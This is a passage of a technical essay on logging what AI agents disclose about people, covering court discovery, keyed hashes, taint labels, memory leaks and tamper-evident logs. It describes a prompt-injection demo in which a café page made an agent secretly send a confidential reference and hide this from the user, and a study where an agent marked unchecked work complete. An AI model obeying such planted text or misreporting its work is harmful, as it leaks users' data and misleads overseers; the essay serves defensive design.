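In the same case, the publishers asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ones instead, but the court refused and ordered it to hand over the full sample, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The court reasoned that the logs were relevant and that anonymising them and restricting who could read them would mitigate the privacy concerns,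 according to Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026). A district judge upheld the order in January 2026 and OpenAI complied. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Courts do not grant every such request. Susskind notes that the magistrate judge refused to make The New York Times produce its staff's AI logs, because they were not relevant to the central issue and lawyers would have needed over 1,300 hours to review them. Anonymising does not help when the case is about one person. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the conversations between ChatGPT and the perpetrator of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British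 Columbia.

A disclosure record with full content would be even more convenient for a litigant than these chat logs, because it is already sorted by person and recipient. An operator that wants to keep less has to decide that before a dispute begins. The publishers have asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

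### Guessing what a hash conceals

A log can hold a hash of the data instead of the data itself. The hash proves what the agent sent, but anyone can test a guess at the data by hashing it and comparing the result with the log. Sharif writes that such a hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is right in the narrow sense that nobody can run the calculation backwards.

If the insurance number has nine digits, there are one billion possible numbers. A single modern graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so an attacker who has one can try them all in one second and will find the right number in half a second on average.

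This works only if the attacker already knows the rest of the hashed text, because Sharif's format hashes all the parameters of a call together. An attacker who doesn't know the user's birth date must try every insurance number with every possible date. A century has about 36,500 days, so at one second per date the search takes about ten hours. If the attacker also lacks the partner's ten-digit phone number, it takes more than eleven million years. Hashing the whole form therefore gives strong protection against a stranger but very little against someone close to the user, such as the partner, who knows everything on the form except the insurance number. An employer's HR department might know as much.

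The recorder can prevent such guessing with a keyed hash, which mixes a long, random secret key into the calculation along with the data. An attacker without the key cannot test a guess, even knowing every other item on the form, because any candidate number could produce any hash, depending on the key. Guessing the key is impractical because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Sharif's format includes an optional random value in each record to detect replayed records, but that value is readable in the log and is not used in the parameter hash.

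The risk now depends on who has the key, because anyone who has it can still run the one-second search. An operator who stores the key beside the log gains little protection against a thief who takes both. An auditor who wants to check a hash needs either the key or someone trustworthy to do the calculation.

Keys also let the recorder hash each value separately, which is more useful. This would be unsafe with plain hashes, because an attacker would no longer need to know the rest of the form. With a keyed hash, the partner can give the operator their phone number, and the operator can compute its hash, search the log for it, and tell the partner which entries match. The log never holds the number itself. However, the same number produces the same hash in every entry, so a reader without the key can still see that two entries concern the same phone.

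Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content, but their record includes a hash of the unencrypted text, apparently computed without a key. Guessing the text is harder there because the attacker would have to reproduce the whole payload, including the tool's response.

### Labels

A user who wants to know what the clinic received can read a category label such as "insurance number", whereas a hash is no use for this, even if it is well protected. The label also takes only a few bytes and is much less harmful in the wrong hands than the number itself.

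For event 3, the recorder can easily get the labels from the booking tool's form, which has a named box for each item. Event 5 is harder because the agent sends the insurer a summary in ordinary prose, and software has to detect that it contains a diagnosis. The software will sometimes miss things, and someone reading the log can't tell whether a label is missing because the software missed the item or because the agent never sent it. Labels can also be revealing in combination. An entry that lists only "name, birth date" but identifies the recipient as an oncology clinic reveals most of the diagnosis.

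Shiina and colleagues chose to record full content because data can reveal more than its sender intended, and they argue that users should be able to inspect each disclosure themselves. Labels alone don't allow that. A reasonable compromise is to put labels and keyed hashes in the record and keep the content encrypted elsewhere for a limited time. The user can then read the text while the errand is recent. After that, the labels remain, and someone who has another copy of the text can still check it against the hashes.

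### A stated purpose is a claim

Most fields describe something the harness can observe, such as when it sent the call, to which server and with what data. The harness cannot observe why the model made the call. If the model writes the purpose field, the entry records only the model's explanation. The model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what led to the call.

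A demonstration by Shiina and colleagues shows that a purpose field can be of little value. A user gave an agent an invented confidential reference and asked it not to send the reference anywhere. Later the user asked for the opening hours of a café, whose web page contained a planted instruction to open a "verification" address with the reference attached and not to mention doing so. The agent followed the planted instruction, then told the user that the café was open from 7 to 7.

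The declaration for that call gave the reason as "execute the model-selected external tool". The surrounding software had supplied this phrase, which would fit any tool call. The recipient field was hardly better, with only "third party" and the number 1. The user could discover the leak because the contents showed the full address, including the reference. CORDE ensures that the user, contents and recipient in a declaration match what leaves, but it has no such check for the reason.

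A reason written by the model would have been more specific and perhaps more misleading, because the model could have repeated the page's pretext, "complete browser verification to view opening hours", which sounds harmless.

Agents' reports about finished work call for the same caution. In Khan and Kumar K S's study, the agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. For 186 of them, there was no test or other check between the edit and the claim. Much of that work may have been sound, but the only evidence for it was the agent's claim. Khan and Kumar K S label each statement in their log by the kind of evidence behind it, so readers can tell what the agent reported from what the software observed.

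A purpose field can follow the same rule. It should quote or point to the user's request and give the model's reason separately, marked as the model's. The harness can sometimes check that reason. If the reason is that the clinic requires an emergency contact, the harness can check whether the booking tool's form makes that field mandatory.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Those are good reasons to omit pages of reasoning, but they apply less to a one-line reason, which an auditor may want because it can turn out to be false.

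### The clinic entry, written twice

Suppose that the user keeps their personal details, and their partner's number, in the agent's standing instructions. An auditor's entry for event 3, with invented names and times, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Sent 3 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Agent | Agent 01, harness version 4.2, with the model name and version that the provider returned |
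| Data subjects | Person A (the user); Person B (emergency contact) |
| Categories of data | Person A: name, birth date, health insurance number. Person B: phone number |
| Source | Standing instructions, last changed 12 October 2026 |
| Recipient | Elm Road Clinic; Elm Road Systems, which runs the booking tool for the clinic |
| Purpose | User's request at 09:12: book a specialist appointment. Model's stated reason for the phone number: "the clinic requires an emergency contact". Harness check: the form marks this box as optional |
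| Authority | User approved the booking tool at 09:13. The approval screen showed the tool's name but not the data |
| Outcome | Data delivered. Task succeeded: appointment on 8 December at 10:40 |
| Content | Keyed hash of each of the four values; encrypted copy in a separate store until 2 January 2027 |

The auditor can see two faults here without knowing who Person A and Person B are. The reason the model gave was false, and the user's approval did not meaningfully cover the phone number, because the user never saw it.

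The user needs the same facts in a different form. Hashes and version numbers would only get in the way. Names replace the codes, and the last digits of the insurance number, which the harness can take from the encrypted copy, let the user check that the clinic has the right one:

> On Thursday 3 December at 09:14, your agent gave Elm Road Clinic your name, date of birth and insurance number (ending 417), and your partner's phone number. Elm Road Systems, which runs the clinic's booking service, also received them. You had asked for a specialist appointment, and you have one on Tuesday 8 December at 10:40. The booking form did not require your partner's number. You can ask the clinic to delete it, and your partner may want to know that the clinic has it.

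## Tracing personal data through the agent and on to others

A recorder has to recognise personal data before it can log it. A booking form has labelled fields, but in the summary for the insurer the recorder has to identify "two years of joint swelling, now on methotrexate" as health data about the user. If it can't, it will either leave the disclosure out of the log or record only that some text went to the insurer.

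Personal data is harder to trace when an agent rewords it. A summary can convey the diagnosis in a letter without repeating any of its phrases, so searching outgoing messages for the letter's wording finds nothing. Inferences are even harder to trace. An agent that asks a taxi firm for a step-free car to a rheumatology clinic has disclosed something about the user's health, though no document it read contains that statement. Facts an agent remembers are also difficult to trace because they may have entered the system weeks earlier, in a conversation that nobody connects with the current task.

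Researchers have built and tested two kinds of recorder. One inspects each outgoing message for personal data, and the other labels the data when it arrives and follows the label.

### Searching messages for personal data

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes a tool that runs on the user's device alongside the harness, reads the web traffic between the harness, the model and the tools, and checks what it finds against a privacy policy. The policy can be the model provider's or a set of rules that the user writes in plain language, such as a ban on giving certain email addresses to search tools.

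Companies write privacy policies for people to read, so AudAgent first converts the policy into a form that software can check. Several language models read the text separately. Each returns a list of entries with five parts: a type of data, how the company collects it, the purpose, which third parties may receive it, and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent treats entries from the same passage as a single entry and keeps it if enough models found it. In the tests, at least three of the four models had to find an entry.

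The argument for voting is a short calculation. Suppose M models judge independently whether an entry belongs in the policy, each is right with probability α, and m of them say that it does. If the entry was as likely as not to belong there beforehand, the probability that it does is now

1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

If four models are each right 80 per cent of the time and three vote in favour, the exponent is 2 and the probability is about 94 per cent. Zheng and colleagues concede that real models are not fully independent, because they may share training data and misread a clause in the same way. Voting can also throw out a correct reading. Only DeepSeek's model found the statement about temporary chats in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, and one vote was not enough to keep it.

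The conversion also loses detail. OpenAI's policy names 29 types of data, and AudAgent's version has 17. AudAgent also reduces purposes to "relevant" or "irrelevant", and counts an item as relevant if it reappears later in the task, for example in a tool call. By that definition, the partner's phone number became relevant as soon as the agent typed it into the clinic's form, so the test cannot identify an unnecessary disclosure.

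While the agent runs, Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio searches each message for names, email addresses, Social Security numbers and similar items. It uses text patterns and small language-processing models, and it runs locally because sending every message to an outside checker would be another disclosure. AudAgent then records whether the item came from the user or a tool, which tool received it, and how long the agent has had it. A fixed hierarchy of terms links specific items to the broader terms used in policies, so an email address counts as "contact information".

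AudAgent checks the agent's actions using automata, simple machines that move between a few states according to fixed rules, with one for each type of data in the policy. The automaton for email addresses moves to "collected" if the policy allows how they were collected, then to "processed" if the use is relevant, and to "disclosed" if the policy allows the recipient. A timer enforces the retention limit. If no permitted move matches what the agent has just done, AudAgent reports a violation, and in blocking mode it stops the message. It also reports any sensitive type of data that the policy does not cover.

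All of this depends on the detector, which misses many personal items. On 100 prompts from the public Promptfoo test set, AudAgent found 75 per cent of the personal items, and 86 per cent of its detections were correct. On 100 samples from Microsoft's own test set for such detectors, it found only 52 per cent, and 64 per cent of its detections were correct. Zheng and colleagues prove that a run that passes their checks contains no violation, but the proof assumes that the detector catches every sensitive item. A detector that misses a quarter of the cases can still be useful for warnings, but a disclosure record that relied on it would be incomplete.

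Speed is less of a problem. In published timings, AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task that took two to four seconds, plus a start-up time of 3.7 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how four agents handle Social Security numbers. A simulated user gave each agent an invented number and made two separate requests, one to search the web for it and one to save it to the user's notes. The tool for saving files was a disguised web search. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all from 2025 or earlier. All four refused the open search. With the disguised tool, GPT-4o still refused, DeepSeek warned the user and asked for confirmation, and Claude and Gemini went ahead without a warning. None of the four providers' privacy policies had an explicit safeguard for Social Security numbers, so AudAgent needed a built-in rule to block them.

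It is debatable whether Claude and Gemini did anything wrong, since the user had asked them to save the number and the tool's description was false. But a recorder that copied the tool's name into the recipient field would have logged a harmless local save when the number had gone to a search company. AudAgent's annotations also give the name of the tool or service as the recipient. It could still block the disguised search, because its rule bans sending Social Security numbers to any tool.

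Detectors like Presidio work best on items with a recognisable format, which joint swelling lacks. AudAgent lets users write rules about combinations, such as a warning when a name, a location and an IP address appear in the same run. These rules only cover combinations that somebody has thought of, so AudAgent would probably not catch the request for a step-free taxi.

### Labelling data when it enters

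A taint label is a tag that stays attached to a piece of data and to whatever software computes from it. A recorder that uses such labels doesn't have to recognise a diagnosis in a summary, because the summary inherits the label of the letter. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system on this principle and called it GAAP, for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy. (CORDE, the system for protected hardware, also tracks data derived from what a user supplies.)

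In an ordinary agent, the model reads the birth date and writes it into a tool call. Once the date is in the model's working text, nobody can say for certain which parts of the output depend on it. GAAP avoids this by having the model write a short program, called a plan, that refers to the data by name. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the plan and keeps track of the labels. Event 3 of the booking errand would go like this:

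1. Before the errand, somebody has annotated the clinic's booking tool. The annotation is a short file that identifies who receives the data and which of the tool's inputs may reappear in its replies.
2. The plan asks for "date of birth" from the private data store, a list of names and values that the user has confirmed. The model can see the names but not the values. The interpreter fetches the value and labels it "date of birth".
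3. The interpreter copies the label to everything it derives from the value. If the plan makes a choice based on the birth date, such as calling a children's clinic for a patient under 18, the steps that depend on the choice get the label too, since the call itself would give away something about the patient's age.
4. When the plan reaches the booking tool, GAAP intercepts the call and checks each item against a permissions database, which pairs items with recipients. If the user has already allowed or refused "date of birth" for this clinic, GAAP follows that decision. Otherwise it pauses and asks.
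5. If the call goes ahead, GAAP adds a row to its disclosure log for each item, with the recipient, the time, and the names and values of the tool's inputs.

The user would get a question about the partner's phone number, which the approval screen in the earlier version of this errand did not show. GAAP also treats the model provider as a recipient, so it needs the user's permission before the model can read the referral letter. This requirement covers much of event 6.

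Annotations make GAAP's questions specific enough to answer. An email discloses its contents to the email provider as well as the recipient, but GAAP can't detect this unless someone has annotated the email tool. Without annotations, the question would have to be whether to share "all filesystem contents with all entities of the email server", rather than one file with one address. Stanley and colleagues want a public library of annotations that outsiders can inspect, because a company that runs a tool may not describe it honestly.

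### When a disclosed fact comes back

Services often return data that the user gave them earlier. Suppose the agent books the appointment on Thursday, and on Friday the user asks it to send the clinic's confirmation to a friend, Sam, who has offered to drive. The agent fetches the confirmation from the clinic's tool and drafts an email. The user may not realise that the clinic prints patients' birth dates on its confirmations.

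GAAP looks up the clinic in its disclosure log and finds four items from Thursday: the user's name, birth date and insurance number, and the partner's phone number. According to the tool's annotation, the clinic's replies may repeat the name and birth date but never the insurance number or phone number. The interpreter therefore labels the confirmation "name" and "date of birth". The permissions database has no decision about giving Sam the birth date, so GAAP prompts the user before it sends the email. If the user agrees, GAAP adds a row to the log for the birth date, with Sam as the recipient.

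Without the log, GAAP would still prompt the user about sending "the confirmation", but the user would have to work out what was in it. The user would also have to do this if they had typed the birth date into the clinic's website by hand, because the log covers only disclosures made through GAAP.

A label shows only what the confirmation might contain. If the clinic has stopped printing birth dates, the log will wrongly list one as disclosed to Sam. A detector that checks the text could correct most of these errors, though it might miss a confirmation that gave the patient's age instead. Because the two methods fail in different ways, a recorder has good reason to use both and to mark each item as either found in the text or possibly included.

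### What GAAP stops and what it costs

Stanley and colleagues ran GAAP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks and tried seven attacks on each, including instructions hidden in files and listings. None of the attacks caused an unauthorised disclosure under GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded against an agent supervised by a second model, and five against Conseca, an earlier system in which an isolated model writes rules for the agent's tool calls. The researchers assembled the test suite themselves, so an independent trial would help. Still, GAAP's perfect score is more believable than a detector's would be, because GAAP doesn't rely on a model's judgement to block disclosures.

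GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks, and 10 per cent worse on AgentDyn, a public set of 60 tasks that need more improvisation. The researchers approved every disclosure in both public sets, so those results measure only whether the agent could do the work. Some failures happened because the model wrote its instructions before it had seen what the tools would return. In one task, the plan used a helper model to find the latest email about a password reset. The helper picked one from an unsafe sender, and the plan used it without further checks.

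The extra planning raised model fees for the two public sets from $28.25 to $80.78, and the average task time from 28 seconds to 188. Over 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't store the answers. Conseca asked only 0.2, because its agent often decided for itself that a disclosure was safe. GAAP asked more because it leaves that decision to the user, though this assumes that users read the questions.

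A more serious weakness is that GAAP treats the user's prompt as public. Users are supposed to write "given my age" instead of "as a 20-year-old", which is unnatural. Someone who types "find me a specialist for my rheumatoid arthritis" sends the diagnosis to the model provider without a label. When the agent then searches the web for the condition, in event 4, GAAP has no labeled data to check or log. If the agent had taken the condition from the referral letter, the search would have had the letter's label. Stanley and colleagues suggest adding software that removes private data from prompts, or treating the entire prompt as private. The first would bring back the detector and its errors, and the second would put a label on almost everything.

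Labels already tend to spread. Some tasks require the model to read a result before it can plan the next step. Once the model has read the referral letter, GAAP can't determine which parts of the next plan reflect it, so it puts the letter's label on every call in that plan, even a request for the weather forecast. Researchers call this taint explosion. A reader learns almost nothing from a record in which every entry is marked "may contain the referral letter".

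GAAP limits excess labels by letting the plan choose which results go back to the model, and none of the 20 tasks failed because of them. But 20 tasks can't show what would happen over a year of use, when the log may list dozens of items for a frequent contact and each reply from that contact gets the labels of every item it might repeat. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar effect with labels for trustworthiness, where a single untrusted web page can cause a whole summary to be labelled untrusted. Its suggested remedies include tracking the source of each claim separately and keeping tool results outside the model's text, where the model can refer to them by name. Labels can also get lost when software rewrites text. The same paper cites a study of shared memory in which blocking the leaks required recording 75 to 90 per cent of the data's lineage (the chain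 of sources it came from).

### Facts the agent remembers

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined long-term memory in five commercial products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In June and July 2026 they opened accounts for two invented people and entered 83 personal attributes, from home address to medical history. Some accounts received the facts in ordinary conversation, others in pasted text, such as an email, that happened to contain phrases like "remember this". The user then asked for something unrelated, such as a summary of the text.

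Gemini was the only product that sent emails by itself in these experiments, so the researchers tested disclosure to outsiders on Gemini alone, using the accounts with pasted text. They counted a leak when a delivered email contained an attribute that appeared nowhere in the current conversation. Gemini put 59 of the 83 attributes (71 per cent) into an email at least once, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9 per cent. The leaked facts included the person's home address, mother's maiden name, immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. The rate for identifiers, such as passport and card numbers, was lower, at 10 per cent.

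The experiment shows that such leaks are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. Jarin and colleagues planted the facts with cues that encourage storage, and assumed that someone would send a prompt that triggers the leak, maliciously or by accident. They describe the result as a proof of concept. Even so, most of the leaked facts were of the kind that is hardest for a pattern-based detector to recognise.

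A record of that session alone would not explain the leak. It would show an email containing a home address, but the source field would be empty because the agent had not opened a file or called a tool to get the address. The user could not have foreseen the leak either. When the facts came from ordinary conversation, asking the products about each attribute by name revealed more than their memory pages did, by an average of 21 percentage points. All five products still disclosed some attributes 48 hours after the researchers used the deletion controls.

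To expose the leak, the record has to connect the email to the conversation in which the agent learned the address. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes an entry each time the harness saves, merges or reloads a memory. Adapted to personal data, and with disclosure and deletion added, the entries would be:

| What happens | What to record | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
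| The agent saves a fact | The message or document it came from; whether the user asked for this; the category and the data subject | Why the agent knows the fact |
| Software merges or rewrites memories | Which memories it combined and which it replaced | Whether the new version repeats something the user deleted |
| The harness loads a memory into the prompt | The memory's identifier, the task and the model provider | Which tasks used the fact, and that the provider received it again |
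| The agent discloses the fact | The memory's identifier, in the source field | Which earlier conversation the disclosure goes back to |
| The user deletes the fact | The time, and which copies and summaries the deletion covered | Whether a copy remains |

With these entries, the user could trace the home address in the email to a memory, and the memory to a pasted message that contained the word "remember". The user would see that they had never asked the agent to keep the address.

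The links work only while the original messages exist. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore says the harness must keep a message for as long as any memory based on it exists, but a user who deletes a chat wants it gone. One compromise is to delete the message's text and keep its identifier, date and category. The record would then show that a memory still exists after the conversation it came from was deleted, which the user probably wants to know.

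In commercial products, only the company can write most of these entries, because the memory is stored on its servers. A recorder on the user's device might log the email, but it could not detect which memory the model had used.

### What outside services receive

Someone who wants to know what a service does with their data usually has only its privacy policy to rely on. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (2026), Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues measured how well these policies match the data that services ask for. They studied custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up for a particular job and share. A creator can connect a GPT to an outside service through an "Action", which lists fields for the model to fill in from the conversation and links to a privacy policy.

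The researchers started with about 343,000 GPTs, some from listings they had collected in April 2024, and analysed the 5,286 that had Actions with readable fields. Their classifier identified 15,392 of the 44,102 fields, or 35 per cent, as requests for personal data. But about a third of those requests are for a web address or a language, which may reveal little about anyone. Another third are more worrying because they can take in the user's whole prompt or conversation.

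Only 792 GPTs, or 15 per cent, had a policy that fully matched the data their Actions could send. Of these, 753 sent no personal data, so just 39 GPTs sent personal data and fully disclosed it. Another 43 per cent had vague or incomplete policies. For 38 per cent, the policy was missing or inaccessible, or did not mention the relevant data. Carrillo and colleagues interpreted the policies with software that makes some mistakes, and creators may have improved their policies since 2024.

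The researchers also built three services to see what ChatGPT would send them. A weather service received the location exactly as the user had typed it. A service with a field called "original_text" received the full prompt, including personal information, although the field's description included an instruction to mask sensitive details such as names. The creator of the real GPT on which this test was based had apparently trusted that instruction to work. In the third test, a CV builder, the model tried to fill every field it could find information for. A recorder should therefore log the data sent in each call rather than rely on the tool's description.

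Many GPTs connect to integrators such as Zapier, which can respond to one call with a chain of calls to other services. A user's record would list Zapier as the recipient, but not the mailing-list or calendar company that received the data next. The user would have to turn to the integrator for that information, and Carrillo and colleagues found that integrators' policies are typically too general to help.

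### Linking the records of different organisations

Tracing the data further requires entries from the organisations that pass it on. In event 5, the user's agent gives the insurer's agent a summary of the referral letter. A useful delegation entry would include the task ("check whether the policy covers a rheumatologist") and any limits on the data's use, as well as the data, the permissions and the result. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a harness can check, without using a model, that an agent acts only within the permissions of the agent that delegated the task. It also calls for each record to show how many times an agent has used a given approval, so an auditor could notice if one approval to share the summary had led to five disclosures.

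These checks work within one operator's system. The insurer's agent acts on the insurer's authority, and the user's harness can record a condition such as "do not share further" but cannot enforce it.

If the insurer keeps a record as well, a reader needs to be able to match the two. The time and the company's name may not be enough when the insurer receives thousands of summaries a day. The sender can solve this by attaching a random identifier to each hand-over. The recipient stores it, and creates a new identifier if it passes the data on. In the errand, with short codes in place of long random ones, this would give:

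| Hand-over | Identifier | Follows from | Who has the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's agent sends a query to the search company | A1 | The user's request | The user and the search company |
| The user's agent sends the summary to the insurer | B1 | The user's request | The user and the insurer |
| The insurer sends the summary to a reinsurer | C1 | B1 | The insurer and the reinsurer |

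A single identifier for the whole errand would be simpler, and developers already use such identifiers to trace a request through many servers. But it would also help companies combine their data. The search company has a query about rheumatoid arthritis that may have no name attached, and the insurer has a named patient. If both had the same identifier, they could match the query to the patient. With separate identifiers, only the user's own record connects the query to the patient.

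Organisations can still dispute matching entries, because each writes its own. A signed receipt would help settle such disputes. When the insurer's agent receives the summary, it could return a short statement with the identifier, the time, a hash of the data and the purpose for which the insurer accepted the data. The insurer signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The insurer could not then plausibly deny receiving the diagnosis, and the user could not claim to have sent something else. The hash should include a random value that both sides store separately, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the data.

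The harness has to check the receipt's signature and match the receipt to a call it made, because a web page could contain text that looks like a receipt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment that found a similar weakness in a simple check of where data came from. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, until the researchers tied each tool's reply to the call that produced it.

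Getting recipients to sign receipts may be harder than the cryptography. A receipt is evidence against the company that issues it, and a search company gains nothing by giving one to every user. A large employer could demand receipts in its contracts, but a private person usually can't. A missing receipt also proves very little, since the data may have arrived anyway.

Even a valid receipt shows only that the insurer had the summary at a certain time. The user's harness can't detect whether an underwriter read it, whether someone copied it into a marketing database, or whether the insurer deleted it when it said it would. The entry for the reinsurer exists only if the insurer writes one. A user covered by the GDPR can ask the insurer who else received the summary, and can quote identifier B1 to help it find the right file, but the answer will depend on what the insurer recorded.

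## Making later changes to the record detectable

An insurer could log that it passed the user's diagnosis to a reinsurer, then delete the entry before the user asks about it. The operator or an intruder can also change records on the user's side, and so can the agent itself if the harness keeps the log where the agent's tools can reach it.

Cryptography can make a record tamper-evident, so that a later change shows up when somebody checks, but it can't stop people from deleting files they control. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot overwrite what it has stored, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

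### Linking each entry to the one before it

In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry. Sharif gives the formula as:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1)))

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 32-byte hash. JCS is a set of rules for writing out a record so that every program gets the same bytes from the same data. Without such rules, two programs that listed the recipient and the time in different orders would get different hashes for the same facts.

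The booking errand takes eight entries if the recorder adds one at the start and one at the end, and uses a single entry for everything sent to the model provider:

| Entry | What it records | Hash it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | None |
| 2 | The agent opens the referral letter | Hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | The agent reads the calendar | Hash of entry 2 |
| 4 | The agent gives the clinic the user's details and the partner's phone number | Hash of entry 3 |
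| 5 | The agent searches the web for the condition | Hash of entry 4 |
| 6 | The agent sends the insurer a summary that includes the diagnosis | Hash of entry 5 |
| 7 | The harness sends the model provider everything the agent read | Hash of entry 6 |
| 8 | The run ends | Hash of entry 7 |

Suppose the user's employer runs the agent and later changes "diagnosis" to "appointment date" in entry 6. Anyone who hashes the altered entry gets a different value from the one stored in entry 7. All the other links still match, so the checker also knows where to look. Deleting entry 6 breaks the chain at the same place, because entry 7 would then follow entry 5 but contain the hash of the deleted entry. Swapping entries 5 and 6 breaks three links.

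The employer can hide the change by putting the new hash of entry 6 into entry 7. This changes entry 7, so its new hash must go into entry 8. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody can detect the forgery from the file alone. To catch it, a checker must have saved the hash of entry 8 before the change.

The saved hash also exposes entries deleted from the end of the record. If the employer deletes entries 6 to 8, the remaining five still form a valid chain. The closing entry is missing, but a crash would have the same effect, and the employer could write a new one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a small open-source library that chains records of how an organisation trains, approves and deploys a model. According to the paper, replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail,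 but this holds only if the checker got the last hash from a separate source.

### Signatures and disappearing keys

Sharif's format also allows the recorder to sign each entry with a private key. An intruder without that key can't repair entries 7 and 8, because the old signatures don't match the new text. But the employer runs the recorder and probably has its key, so signatures protect better against intruders than against the employer. Signatures also don't reveal that entries were deleted from the end of the record, since every remaining entry still has a valid signature.

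An intruder who takes over the machine may find the key there. Schneier and Kelsey's solution was to use a new key for every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret first key, A₀. After each entry, the logging machine computes the next key from the current one and destroys the current one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

Each key authenticates the chain up to its own entry. An intruder who arrives just after entry 6 finds the key for entry 7 but can't run the hash backwards to get the earlier keys, so they can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and will detect the gap when it next receives the log. From entry 7 onwards, the intruder can write anything. The method also assumes that the employer running the logging machine was honest when the log began, because an employer that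 kept a copy of A₀ could recompute the earlier keys and forge old entries.

### Proving that one entry belongs

Checking a chain may expose more of the record than a dispute requires. In Sharif's format, an auditor needs entries 7 and 8 in full to check entry 6 against the saved hash of entry 8. A long log could have thousands of later entries, many of them about other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The recorder first hashes each of the eight entries, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes the results two at a time until only one, the root, remains:

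- h12, h34, h56 and h78, each from two entries' hashes
- h1234 from h12 and h34, and h5678 from h56 and h78
- the root from h1234 and h5678

If the employer alters entry 6, four of the fifteen hashes change: h6, h56, h5678 and the root. A checker who saved the original root will see that the new one is different.

To prove that entry 6 belongs to the record, the employer gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes the entry to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the saved root, the entry is genuine. The auditor has not read any of the other seven entries. (One of the three hashes is of a single neighbouring entry, so it needs protection against guessing.)

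Doubling the number of entries in a batch adds only one hash to the proof. A batch of 100 entries needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes, because six hashes cover only 64 entries and seven cover up to 128.

The saving is much larger in big logs. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), tested a tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belonged took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their design can also prove that new entries were added without changing earlier ones. Suppose the user saved the root, h1234, when the record had four entries. When the record reaches eight entries, the employer supplies the new root and h5678. If h1234 and h5678 combine to give the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

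Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on the same two kinds of proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) also has the log put one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will examine it. Few users would check the log by hand, but an app on the user's phone could save the 32-byte root after each errand and check that the next root extends it.

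### Two versions for two readers

The employer could also keep two complete records, one with the diagnosis in entry 6 and one without, and show the first to the regulator and the second to the user. Each version would have its own valid chain, signatures and root, so each reader's checks would succeed. The two readers could discover the deception only by comparing roots.

In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, readers pass the roots they receive to one another or to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Anchoring achieves the same result without requiring readers to know each other. The operator regularly deposits the latest root with an outside party or posts it in a public place, where every reader can find the same value.

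| Method | What it exposes | What the checker must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edits, deletions and reordering, unless the forger repaired the later hashes | The whole record |
| Hash chain and a saved last hash | The same changes even after repairs, and a cut-off ending | The whole record, and the hash saved before the change |
| Signatures | Edits, deletions and reordering by anyone without the private key | The whole record and the public key |
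| Merkle tree | A change to one entry, or any change at all if the checker has the full batch | The saved root, and either one entry with its proof or the full batch |
| Anchored root | All of these changes up to the latest anchor, and conflicting versions | The record or a proof, and knowledge of where the operator publishes its roots |

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring in one system and measured each part. Their recorder closes a batch after every 100 events, say, and computes the batch's Merkle root, Mₜ. It then links the batch to the one before:

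Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

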